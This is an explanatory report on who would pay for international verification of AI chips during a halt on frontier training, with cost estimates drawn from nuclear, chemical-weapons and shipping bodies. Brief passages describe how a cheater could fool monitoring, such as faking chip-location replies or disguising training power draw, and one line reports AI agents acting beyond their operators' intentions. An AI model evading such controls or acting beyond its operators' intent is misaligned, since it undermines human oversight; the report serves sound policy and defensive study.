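# Paying for international AI compute verification during a halt on frontier training

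## What verification of a training halt consists of, and who could pay for it

Compute verification means checking which AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners run on them, so that states can judge whether other states are keeping an agreement. The agreement here is a training halt, which would stop the training of AI models above a set size or capability for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. No such halt exists, but several groups of researchers have drafted one. They have written at length about what inspectors would look at and which instruments they would use, but very little about who would pay the inspectors.

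The money could come from dues that states owe to an international body, compulsory charges on the firms that develop AI or make its chips, or national programmes that donors top up. Nobody has yet paid for AI verification on the scale a halt would need, so most of the evidence about how these arrangements work comes by analogy from bodies that deal with nuclear material, chemical weapons, shipping and telecommunications.

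### Why states would check chips

If a state stops training while a rival secretly continues, it gives up an advantage and gets nothing in return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, argues that fear of this outcome may keep states from limiting their own AI development at all. A halt between rivals therefore needs some way for each to check whether the other has stopped training.

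Chips are the natural thing to check. Training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs a finished one, both happen on expensive, specialised chips at the frontier, and training takes a great many of them at once. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimated that OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A training run of that size and length is hard to disguise as another use of the chips.

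Small collections of chips matter much less. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which argues for a halt.) Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the draft uses as its unit of capacity, cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's calculations, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The draft would therefore require any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility,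 and would let anything smaller stay where it is.

Very few firms can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle record every new AI chip as it leaves.

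Chips already sold are a harder problem, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company. The facilities Epoch identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites through public sources, so a determined effort by governments would find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

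The search may also get more expensive with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, about 370 H100s could do what 10,000 do now, and inspectors would have to search for far smaller buildings. Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithm research partly for this reason. If some of that research continued anyway, a verification budget that looked adequate in the first year would cover less of the necessary search each year.

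### Research, an inspectorate and a monitoring network

The work divides into three parts, which cost money in rather different ways.

Research comes first, because some of the tools do not exist yet. One of these is the network tap, a device that would intercept the data passing between chips in a data centre. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to use that data to show that the cluster ran the workload its owner declared and nothing else. Before rival governments will trust the tap, somebody has to solve that problem, design and manufacture the device, build a small cluster that both sides can physically secure, and pay a skilled team to try to cheat the system.

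The inspectorate consists of the staff who visit data centres and chip factories, along with their training, travel and laboratories. On a routine visit they might count chips, examine them for tampering and audit the site's security. The MIRI draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in any one country, and the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the request. A body that may have to send a team at a day's notice has to employ that team in quiet years too, so much of the cost is salaries that must be paid every month.

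The monitoring network is the equipment that stays on site and reports between visits, and the centre that analyses its data. For a data centre, the equipment could include tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses a similar system. Scher and colleagues quote its count of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The network of stations that detect nuclear tests is another example. This equipment needs a large initial payment, then funding for upkeep for as long as the agreement lasts.

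Some of this verification could begin at once. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier technical work lists chip counts, site visits and cameras as needing only current technology, provided the agreement gives inspectors physical access. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how loyal the people involved in cheating are and how well they can lie. Other methods might be about a year away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check that exported chips stay where they should, have legitimate buyers and are not used for prohibited work. They wrote with US export controls in mind, but suggest that the same mechanisms could help monitor international agreements.

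Remote methods are further off. Several servers can roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to their signals, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake the replies. Drawing on an earlier estimate by other researchers, Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand covert attack by a capable state. They expect less secure versions to be available in months. Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get round both the on-chip and the off-chip technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

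Under the MIRI draft, owners must switch off any chips that verification cannot give enough assurance about, and inspectors must keep confirming that the chips stay off. Slow research on verification tools would therefore leave expensive hardware idle, so data-centre owners have a direct interest in good tools, whatever they think about AI risk.

### The position in December 2026

Some of the pressure for such tools came from inside the industry. In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. In September, after incidents in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to "pace the frontier", according to Nautilus.

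Early in October more than two dozen researchers, from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. The pause might last ten years. Existing training-capable chips would stay in use until the new ones replaced them. Until then, governments would have to register the vast majority of them and verify that nobody was training on them. Inspectors would therefore have less work in the long run, but about as much early on as under any other proposal. The researchers also assume that the United States and China each want to pause, provided they can confirm that the other is pausing. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told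 Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part.

That willingness is missing so far. According to Nautilus, both governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they did agree in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding.

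There was little progress toward a halt in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US and Chinese presidents reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but did not record it in a written statement. VOA also reports that President Trump declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. As of December 2026 there is no binding international halt, and neither the United States nor China, the two states that matter most, has offered one.

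### What a halt would change for whoever pays

Verification of a halt would need funding quickly, whereas an ordinary regulator can build up its staff and equipment over many years. Under the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. A legislature that votes on spending once a year might not approve any money within those 120 days.

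The end of a fixed-term halt is another deadline, because states will need tools that can check limited training by then. Without them, states would have to extend the halt or let training resume unchecked. The tools take two to five years to develop, so research money that arrives in the final year is of little use.

A halt would also shift money within the industry. Firms would stop spending on large training runs but could keep selling access to existing models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary American pause, enforced by having companies devote all their computing capacity to inference. A hardwired pause would change more for chipmakers, who would lose one product line and gain another. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group behind the paper, argues that chips built around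 a single approved model would become more attractive during a pause, because they make little commercial sense while new models keep replacing old ones. That seems plausible, but total chip sales could still rise or fall, and the MIRI draft would also allow its governing council to cap annual production. A charge on large training runs would raise nothing during a halt, but a charge on inference income might raise a substantial amount.

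### Kinds of money, and the temptation to leave the bill to others

*Assessed contributions* are payments that member states owe to an international body under an agreed formula. A table called the scale of assessments sets each member's percentage of the budget.

*Voluntary contributions* are money, staff or equipment that a state or private donor gives by choice, often for a named purpose.

*Levies* are compulsory charges on firms, which a government or international body could set by their sales, chips, computing capacity or revenue.

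*National budgets* are money that governments control and spend through their own agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes and DARPA, the American defence research agency, might fund verification research from this source, and that philanthropists might fund it too.

All four face the problem of *free riding*, which is enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose ten households share an unlit lane, and three of them pay for a lamp. The other seven can see by it too, without leaving any less light for the three who paid. Economists call the lamp's light a *public good*, meaning that nobody can easily shut others out of the benefit and that one person's use does not reduce another's. Each household does best if the others buy the lamp, but if all ten wait for that, the lane stays dark.

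Verification is largely a public good. If inspectors confirm that neither the United States nor China is training a dangerous model, people in every other country share any resulting safety, including in countries that paid nothing. The fit is imperfect because an inspectorate could withhold its detailed findings from states that do not pay.

### Who pays under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft covers funding in a single sentence of Article III. Members of the agreement's Executive Council fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council decides. The Council also adopts the budget, and it acts only by consensus. At first its only members are the United States and China, so either country could block the budget.

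All other parties would owe nothing to the regular budget unless they joined the Council. The two states that pay would also approve challenge inspections, appoint the director and be able to veto the technical body's decisions, so it is probably fairer to describe the arrangement as paying for control than as free riding by the other parties. It avoids a long negotiation over what every other country owes, but with only two payers, nobody else would be there to cover the shortfall if one stopped paying.

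Much of the work would fall outside that shared budget. Each state would have to find and consolidate the chips on its own territory and run a domestic agency to police research. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, building on their intelligence services, and the technical body would give them everything it collects. The technical body would lead the development of better monitoring tools while the parties "support these efforts", but the draft leaves the details to an unwritten annex. The draft therefore combines assessed contributions with heavy national spending. Articles II to XV contain no levy on firms and specify no amounts for either contributions or national spending.

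## What the build-out would cost

The MIRI draft contains no figures, so the cost of verification has to be estimated by comparison with other bodies or by arithmetic. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) compared the annual budgets of 20 existing international organisations, sorted into six groups by function. An AI body that builds scientific consensus might cost $5 million to $50 million a year. Political coordination and the enforcement of standards would each cost $50 million to $500 million, and crisis response $100 million to $1 billion. Joint research and the sharing of AI's benefits would cost the most, at $1 billion to $10 billion each.

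Verifying a halt fits best under enforcing standards, and Curl's main example of that is the IAEA. He doubts that the comparison with AI holds, because only a few countries build nuclear weapons, whereas many companies, research groups and governments develop AI, and an inspectorate would struggle to monitor them all. Verifying a training halt partly avoids this problem because inspectors would check chips rather than developers, and Curl agrees that regulating hardware would make enforcement easier. But he adds that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the hardware supply chain and have little reason to give control to an international body when they can set export rules themselves. He therefore expects politics to be a bigger obstacle than money.

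The range of $50 million to $500 million comes from the yearly budgets of established organisations, most of which bought their first equipment long ago. A halt would need instruments at every large data centre within a few years, so the range is a fair benchmark for running costs but probably too low for the initial purchase.

### What nuclear verification costs now

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Much of that pays for work on nuclear power, safety, medicine and farming. The verification programme, known as safeguards, gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. The safeguards figure is the relevant one for estimating the cost of an inspectorate, rather than the regular budget or the agency's total resources of €759 million, which include voluntary contributions and money it still hopes to raise.

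Even that figure excludes management and administration, for which the agency budgets €94.6 million separately. If safeguards carried a proportionate share of this, the programme would cost about €219 million. The figure also excludes some research funded outside the regular budget. Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that the regular budget must pay for inspections, but voluntary contributions can pay for training and for research on new instruments. Twenty-three member states ran programmes for such contributions in 2023.

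The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2024 workload gives roughly €130,000 to €170,000 a year per location, depending on whether one counts the administrative share. This average covers both large plants and small stores of material, so it is a poor guide to the cost at any one of them. Still, a year of nuclear inspection at a typical location may cost less than a single top-end AI server.

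Costs tend to grow with the number of sites. The safeguards programme cost €131 million in 2014, so its budget has risen by about 31% in cash terms over twelve years. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says safeguards will probably need still more money because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep increasing.

The nuclear test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, is a better model for a monitoring network. Its treaty has not yet entered into force, but its stations already monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a budget of $139.3 million for each of 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2025 the organisation had 325 staff and 293 certified stations, out of the 321 the treaty provides for, plus 16 laboratories. The budget works out at about $475,000 a year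 per certified station, including the headquarters and data centre in Vienna.

The International Data Centre, which analyses the data the stations send, employs 103 people. The division that builds and maintains the stations employs 78, and the one that prepares for on-site inspections employs 33. An AI verification body would probably also need a large permanent staff to interpret the readings after its sensors were installed.

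Signatories built the CTBTO network over almost three decades, so no single year's accounts show what it cost to install. The accounts do show that the network still needs capital spending. The CTBTO spent about $158 million in 2025, more than its annual budget, partly because it drew $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund. More than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support that year. The CTBTO has put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep doing so. Monitoring devices in AI data centres would probably need replacing much sooner, since owners replace their chips every few years and a device built for one generation may not fit the next.

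### Research, and a data centre that keeps secrets

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, for the research that has to come before the build-out. The programme would develop a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips and a small added processor that checks and encrypts the data passing through them. A chip's owner could use these to prove, for example, how much computation went into a model without revealing the model.

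The $30 million would pay for a mature prototype. Chipmakers would then have to turn it into a product, taking account of energy use, performance and maintenance, and Ammann and Dalrymple do not estimate what that would cost. Their figure also covers only one family of devices. Network taps, power meters and methods for re-running a sample of a data centre's work would need separate projects.

Teams also need hardware to experiment on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that published recommendations on managing automated AI research in 2026. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, which could be as much as the whole Ammann and Dalrymple programme.

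The only detailed cost estimate for a specialised data centre comes from work with a purpose other than verification. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would run finished AI models while protecting them from theft or tampering by the most capable states. According to the Institute for Progress, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277 million to $345 million.

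A verifiable data centre has to let a distrustful outsider confirm what its chips are doing, which conflicts to some extent with keeping it secure. RAND's design limits connections to the outside world and restricts physical access, but verification requires letting inspectors in and monitoring data out. Each extra sensor also gives an attacker another possible way in. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends building the secure centre and the verifiable one separately.

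A verifiable centre could cost more or less than RAND's. RAND believes that its centre needs no research breakthrough, whereas the Institute for Progress expects a full prototype of a verifiable centre to take a series of pilot projects, which suggests a higher cost. But a verifiable centre might not need the most expensive protection against theft. RAND's numbers are a better fit for the centre that would analyse monitoring data during a halt, because it would hold confidential information about rival companies and governments, each of which would want to keep its own information from the others.

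### An illustrative estimate

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. Some of the inputs come from the sources above, and others are guesses chosen to show how the total varies.

Both cases start from 20 million chips, close to the worldwide total that Koopmanschap and Barten report. In the low case, owners have gathered them into 200 sites of 100,000 chips each, while in the high case they are spread across 2,000 sites of 10,000. Both cases assume two inspectors per site, and that total also has to cover chip factories and a reserve for challenge inspections.

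An inspector costs $250,000 a year in the low case and $400,000 in the high case, including travel, training and laboratories. For comparison, the CTBTO's budget is about $430,000 per staff member, but that budget also covers stations and contractors.

The price of a monitoring device is the least certain input. The low case assumes a $400 device on each server of eight chips, or $50 per chip. The high case assumes $4,000 per server, or $500 per chip. Each year the verifier spends a tenth of the equipment's original price on repairs and replacements.

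| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| **One-off costs** | | |
| Research projects at $30 million each | 3 projects: $90 million | 10 projects: $300 million |
| Test clusters | 1 at $20 million: $20 million | 5 at $50 million: $250 million |
| Monitoring devices for 20 million chips | $50 per chip: $1,000 million | $500 per chip: $10,000 million |
| Analysis centre, at RAND's prices | 1 proof of concept: $37 million | 2 enterprise-scale: $690 million |
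| **One-off total** | **$1,147 million** | **$11,240 million** |
| **Yearly costs** | | |
| Inspectors | 400 at $250,000: $100 million | 4,000 at $400,000: $1,600 million |
| Analysts | 100 at $250,000: $25 million | 300 at $400,000: $120 million |
| Upkeep of devices and centres | $104 million | $1,069 million |
| **Yearly total** | **$229 million** | **$2,789 million** |

The high case has two analysis centres because the United States and China might each refuse to rely on one that the other could influence. Over five years, the low case costs about $2.3 billion and the high case about $25 billion. Running costs in the low case are well within Curl's range for a standards body, but in the high case they are more than five times the range's upper limit.

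The total depends most on the price of the devices. Raising that price from $50 to $500 per chip, with every other input at its low value, increases the five-year bill from $2.3 billion to $15.8 billion. Raising only the number of sites, from 200 to 2,000, increases it to $6.8 billion. Changing any other single input from its low to its high value adds $1 billion or less. Paying for the larger research programme and all five test clusters adds only $440 million.

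Nobody can yet say which device price is realistic, because the price depends on what the device has to do. The cheapest option might be a power meter for a whole building. According to the Institute for Progress, training usually draws more power than inference and shows large peaks as thousands of chips work in step. If meters could reliably tell the two apart, the verifier might spend far less than $50 per chip. But an owner might disguise training by changing how it draws power, and nobody yet knows whether the meters would still work then. The Ammann and Dalrymple design is at the other extreme, with an additional processor and an enclosure built into every chip.

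Research on cheap devices that are hard to fool is good value. If a $30 million project had only a one-in-ten chance of cutting the device price from $500 to $250 per chip, the expected saving on 20 million chips would be $500 million, before counting upkeep. This argument works only if the cheaper device is as hard to fool as the $500 one.

The number of sites depends on the agreement's terms. Without the MIRI draft's consolidation rule, the same 20 million chips might stay in 20,000 sites of 1,000 each, and two inspectors per site would cost $10 billion a year even at the lower rate. The rule would save the verifier most of that cost by requiring owners to move their chips at their own expense.

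Inspectors and devices are also partial substitutes. The Institute for Progress thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement before better tools exist would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes about five employees rather than two, which in the high case would raise the cost of inspectors from $1.6 billion to $4 billion a year.

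The estimate omits at least two potentially large items. One is the search for undeclared chips, which would fall mainly to intelligence agencies whose budgets are secret. The other is the computing for spot checks, in which a verifier re-runs a small part of a data centre's work to see whether the results match the owner's declaration. Re-running one-thousandth of the work of 20 million chips would take about 20,000 chips, which would cost around $625 million at the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues (roughly $31,000 per H100).

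### What the owners would pay

The totals above exclude what a halt would cost the companies that own data centres. These costs would not appear in the verifier's budget, but the owners would lobby because of them.

Apart from the devices themselves, the most obvious cost is installation, because working servers may have to stop while the devices are fitted. As a rough estimate, if each chip costs $31,000 and its owner writes that off evenly over five years, each day a chip sits idle wastes about $17, or roughly $340 million a day for 20 million chips. Three days of downtime for all of them would cost owners about $1 billion, as much as the devices in the low case. The real loss could be smaller, because some chips would be used less during a halt on training, and owners could schedule installation for when they would have been replacing equipment anyway.

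Staff time is a smaller burden. Companies would need people to escort inspectors, update the chip register and stop confidential information from leaking. As a rough comparison, Curl cites the average of $2.2 million that publicly traded companies spend complying with the financial reporting rules of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If the 45 or so companies he counts as able to build their own foundation models each spent that much a year on inspections, the total would be about $100 million a year.

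The largest cost by far could come from the MIRI draft's rule that owners switch off chips that inspectors cannot check well enough. If owners had to switch off 5% of the 20 million chips, they would lose about $6 billion a year on idle hardware, again assuming $31,000 per chip spread over five years. That is more than ten times the high-case total for research projects and test clusters.

How costs are divided between the two budgets is partly a choice. If the agreement required owners to buy the monitoring devices, the verifier's one-off cost would fall from $1.1 billion to about $150 million in the low case, and from $11.2 billion to $1.2 billion in the high case. Its yearly costs would fall to $129 million and $1.8 billion. Total spending would stay the same, but states would have to raise far less. The monitoring would be somewhat less trustworthy, because a company that buys and installs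 its own device has more chances to tamper with it. The verifier could limit that risk by approving the design, choosing the manufacturer and sealing each device itself.

### A small share of a very large industry

These sums look modest beside the industry's spending. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of that goes on things other than AI, but the total also excludes heavy investment by other AI companies. The verifier's first-year costs, including all the one-off purchases, would equal about 0.2% of that amount in the low case and 1.9% in the high case. Its yearly costs after that would equal 0.03% and 0.4%.

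The comparison shows that the world can afford verification, but it does not follow that anyone will pay for it. The four companies decide for themselves how to spend their money, and they invest because they expect a return. A verification body would earn little or nothing. Unless governments tax the companies, the money has to come from public budgets, where officials will weigh a billion dollars against schools or defence. It will not help a foreign ministry find the money that the cost is only 0.2% of what the companies invest.

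Nuclear verification shows how hard even small sums are to collect. The IAEA's entire regular budget equals less than a tenth of one percent of the four companies' planned investment, yet its members rejected a proposal to raise it in line with inflation for 2026 and 2027. According to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, members also owed the agency €124.2 million in contributions, equal to nearly a third of what it had assessed for 2025.

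A halt would also weaken the comparison with industry spending, because companies that could no longer train larger models might cut their investment sharply. The $725 billion in industry spending would then shrink in the same year that verification payments were largest, and a charge set as a share of investment would raise less than planned.

People may be scarcer than money at first. The Institute for Progress reports that, even on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Ten research projects, each costing $30 million over three years, would spend $100 million a year. If most of that went on staff at $400,000 each, the projects would need around 250 people, about five times the current number.

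## Dues assessed on states

An inspectorate would struggle to keep a permanent staff without knowing roughly what its income will be next year. Assessed contributions are the usual solution because members owe them even if they object to the inspectors' recent work.

Dues are legally harder to stop than donations, because a member that stops paying breaks an obligation, while a donor is free to stop giving. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions". It is also easy to see which members have not paid. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 94 states that had paid that year's dues in full by late July and 27, including China and Russia, that had paid part of them, but the United States is in neither group.

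Dues also make planning easier. The UN fixes each member's percentage of the budget for three years at a time. A director can therefore work out what each member will owe under a given budget and sign contracts on that basis, though the money may still come late.

The best argument for dues is probably that they protect the organisation's independence. Curl proposes that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost all voluntary contributions. He reasons that it will sometimes have to make decisions that upset the United States or China, and that either could retaliate by withdrawing money. His example is the World Health Organization, which gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's money. This is unproven, but an AI inspectorate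 would constantly face the same suspicion, because its job is to report whether its members are cheating.

Voluntary funding raises similar worries in nuclear inspection. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that such funding can make the IAEA less neutral and give funders too much influence over its priorities. The United States has long been a major voluntary contributor, and China has become a significant one.

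Applying Curl's principle to a halt means deciding what counts as core. Salaries for inspectors and analysts clearly count. Research is easier to leave to donors, as the IAEA partly does. It seems safer to count monitoring devices as core, even though a donor could fund them as a one-off purchase, because if the donor pulled out halfway through, half the data centres would have no devices. Dues would then have to cover about $440 million a year, averaged over five years, in the low case of the earlier estimate.

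### How the IAEA works out each member's bill

The IAEA is the closest analogy to an AI inspectorate, and its method has three steps.

The UN scale divides costs among member states by capacity to pay. The UN takes each country's gross national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods, and adjusts it downward for countries with heavy debts or low income per person. No member pays less than 0.001% of the UN's regular budget or more than 22%. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, pay at most 0.01% each.

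The IAEA then adjusts for membership, because some UN members do not belong to it. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows the calculation for 2026. The UN percentages of the agency's members add up to 99.965%. The agency raises the largest payer, the United States, from 22% to 25%, and leaves the 21 members at the 0.001% minimum where they are. Everyone else accounts for 77.944% of the UN scale but has to cover only 74.979% of the IAEA's, so the agency multiplies each of their rates by

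74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.96196

South Africa's UN rate of 0.251% becomes 0.241%, and China's 20.004% becomes about 19.24%. The IAEA calls the result a member's base rate.

Finally, the agency splits its budget into €172.4 million for safeguards, including some capital spending, and €266.6 million for everything else. (Both sums are partly in dollars, and the agency's tables count a dollar as a euro.) Members pay their base rate on the non-safeguards part. For safeguards, some members pay less under an arrangement called *shielding*, and 32 others make up the difference.

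Shielding began in 1971, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required every state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. As Mayhew and Kirsten explain, most of the states newly subject to inspection were developing countries, and the members agreed to relieve them of part of the cost. In 2006 the agency began to phase out the discount, over seven years for the better-off shielded states and 25 years for the least developed. As of 2026, only the least developed states still get a discount, and they pay 88% of the full rate.

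The shielding discount is now tiny. A least developed country at the UN's 0.01% ceiling has a base rate of about 0.0096%. It owes roughly €25,600 for the general budget and €14,600 for safeguards, and would owe €2,000 more without shielding. Members agreed to the discount to bring poorer states in, took 35 years to start removing it, and will not finish until the early 2030s. Relief in an AI agreement should probably have an end date, since without one it is likely to be more or less permanent.

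### What happens to states that do not pay

The CTBTO's formula is simpler. Article II of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996; text from the Centre for International Law) divides all the organisation's costs by the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The treaty has no separate rate for verification and no shielding.

If the United States stayed out of a halt, the remaining members' UN rates would cover only 78% of the budget. A simple proportional adjustment for membership would raise each of their bills by about 28%.

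Under the test-ban treaty, a member loses its vote once it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years. The other members can let it keep voting if the failure to pay was beyond its control. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rule, and the IAEA can also suspend a member's vote after about two years. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is stricter. Its *Arrears of Contributions* (1991) cites a rule that a member loses its vote if it has not paid within one year of the due date.

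Curl wants penalties of this kind but also some flexibility for states in serious financial trouble. During its 2011 debt crisis, Greece had to choose between closing its research institutes and defaulting on its fees to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member. Penalties also need not involve votes, since the International Telecommunication Union can pause technical assistance to members that do not pay.

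The threat of losing a vote probably works best on small states, which value a vote in an international body and have low dues. A large payer can run up a big debt before it loses its vote. If the United States were assessed $110 million a year, it could fall almost $220 million behind before the two-year rule took effect.

Taking away the vote of a country that hasn't paid would hardly work under the MIRI draft, in which the United States and China are at first the only members of the council that sets the budget. If one lost its vote, the other would run the agreement alone, and neither would sign up to that. A two-member council would need some other penalty, perhaps a right for the country that has paid to suspend its own obligations. That would be a strong incentive to pay, but an unpaid bill would then put the whole halt at risk.

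### Charging by ships, trade or weapons

The UN scale is based on national income, so a state that builds a thousand data centres pays no more than an equally rich state that builds none. Some organisations divide costs by a different measure. Curl recommends one that tracks how much each member benefits, and cites the IMO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as examples.

The IMO bases dues on membership, wealth and the size of a member's merchant fleet. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1963) set a basic sum of $2,000, $4,000 or $10,000, depending on the member's UN assessment percentage, and added one share for every 1,000 tons of shipping. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) also has a minimum payment, for which full members divide a small part of the budget equally.

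Registered tonnage is a poor guide to who owns the ships. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest ship registers at the start of 2026, while owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets. Liberia and the Marshall Islands each pay the UN's minimum share of 0.001%, but dues based on tonnage make them major payers because so many foreign owners register ships there.

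A charge on AI chips would raise the same question, because a data centre and its owner may be in different countries. Suppose American firms put a million chips in Malaysia, 5% of a world total of 20 million. If dues followed location, Malaysia would owe $25 million of a $500 million budget, about fifteen times the $1.6 million it would owe on the UN scale. It could recover the money by charging the owners $25 per chip, a negligible amount for them. If dues followed ownership, the United States would owe the $25 million, but owners could register subsidiaries in other countries, as shipowners do, to move the dues there.

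The WTO divides its costs by share of international trade, which favours countries with large domestic economies and charges small trading nations more. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists Ireland's share as 1.877%, about four times its UN rate for 2025 to 2027. India's share was 2.341%, roughly double its UN rate, and Japan's was 3.791%, a little over half its UN rate. The American share was roughly 11% in 2024, half its UN rate, according to The Daily Star's *US 'in arrears' at WTO* (2025). These comparisons are approximate because the years differ. Liberia and Lesotho each owed 0.015%, fifteen times the UN minimum.

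Chemical weapons inspection has a rule that is closer to what a halt might need. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires a state that has chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and for the inspectors who verify their storage and destruction. The same applies to factories that made the weapons. The OPCW runs the inspections, and its Executive Council can make exceptions in particular cases. Members share the organisation's other costs according to the UN scale of assessments.

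The equivalent for a halt would be to bill each state for the inspection of its own data centres. In the low case, two inspectors cost $500,000 a year per site, so a country with ten sites would owe $5 million a year. All members would share the cost of headquarters, analysts and research. The rule seems fair, because the states that own the chips create most of the work. But the analogy is imperfect, because a state that destroys its chemical weapons can expect the inspection bill to end, whereas data centres would keep running and need inspection for as long as the agreement lasted.

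The convention also covers two states that verify each other. If the Executive Council finds their arrangement good enough, the OPCW can limit itself to complementary checks, which all members pay for according to the UN scale. This could suit the United States and China, which would each run a separate verification effort under the MIRI draft anyway. They would pay for most of the checking themselves, and other states would pay a modest amount for an independent body to confirm the results.

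### Splitting a $500 million budget

The table divides a $500 million budget among states, once by the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 and once by a *compute key*, which is each country's share of installed AI computing capacity. That budget is slightly more than dues would have to cover in the low case and is the top of Curl's range for a standards body.

The compute shares are assumptions, because the location of most frontier chips is not publicly known. The table assumes that most of the chips are in the United States and that China is a distant second. It also assumes that every UN member joins and that all chips count equally.

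| Country | UN rate | Dues by UN scale | Assumed compute share | Dues by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $110.0 million | 70% | $350 million |
| China | 20.004% | $100.0 million | 15% | $75 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $34.7 million | 2% | $10 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $28.5 million | 1% | $5 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $20.0 million | 1% | $5 million |
| France | 3.858% | $19.3 million | 1% | $5 million |
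| South Korea | 2.349% | $11.7 million | 1% | $5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.217% | $6.1 million | 1% | $5 million |
| India | 1.106% | $5.5 million | 1% | $5 million |
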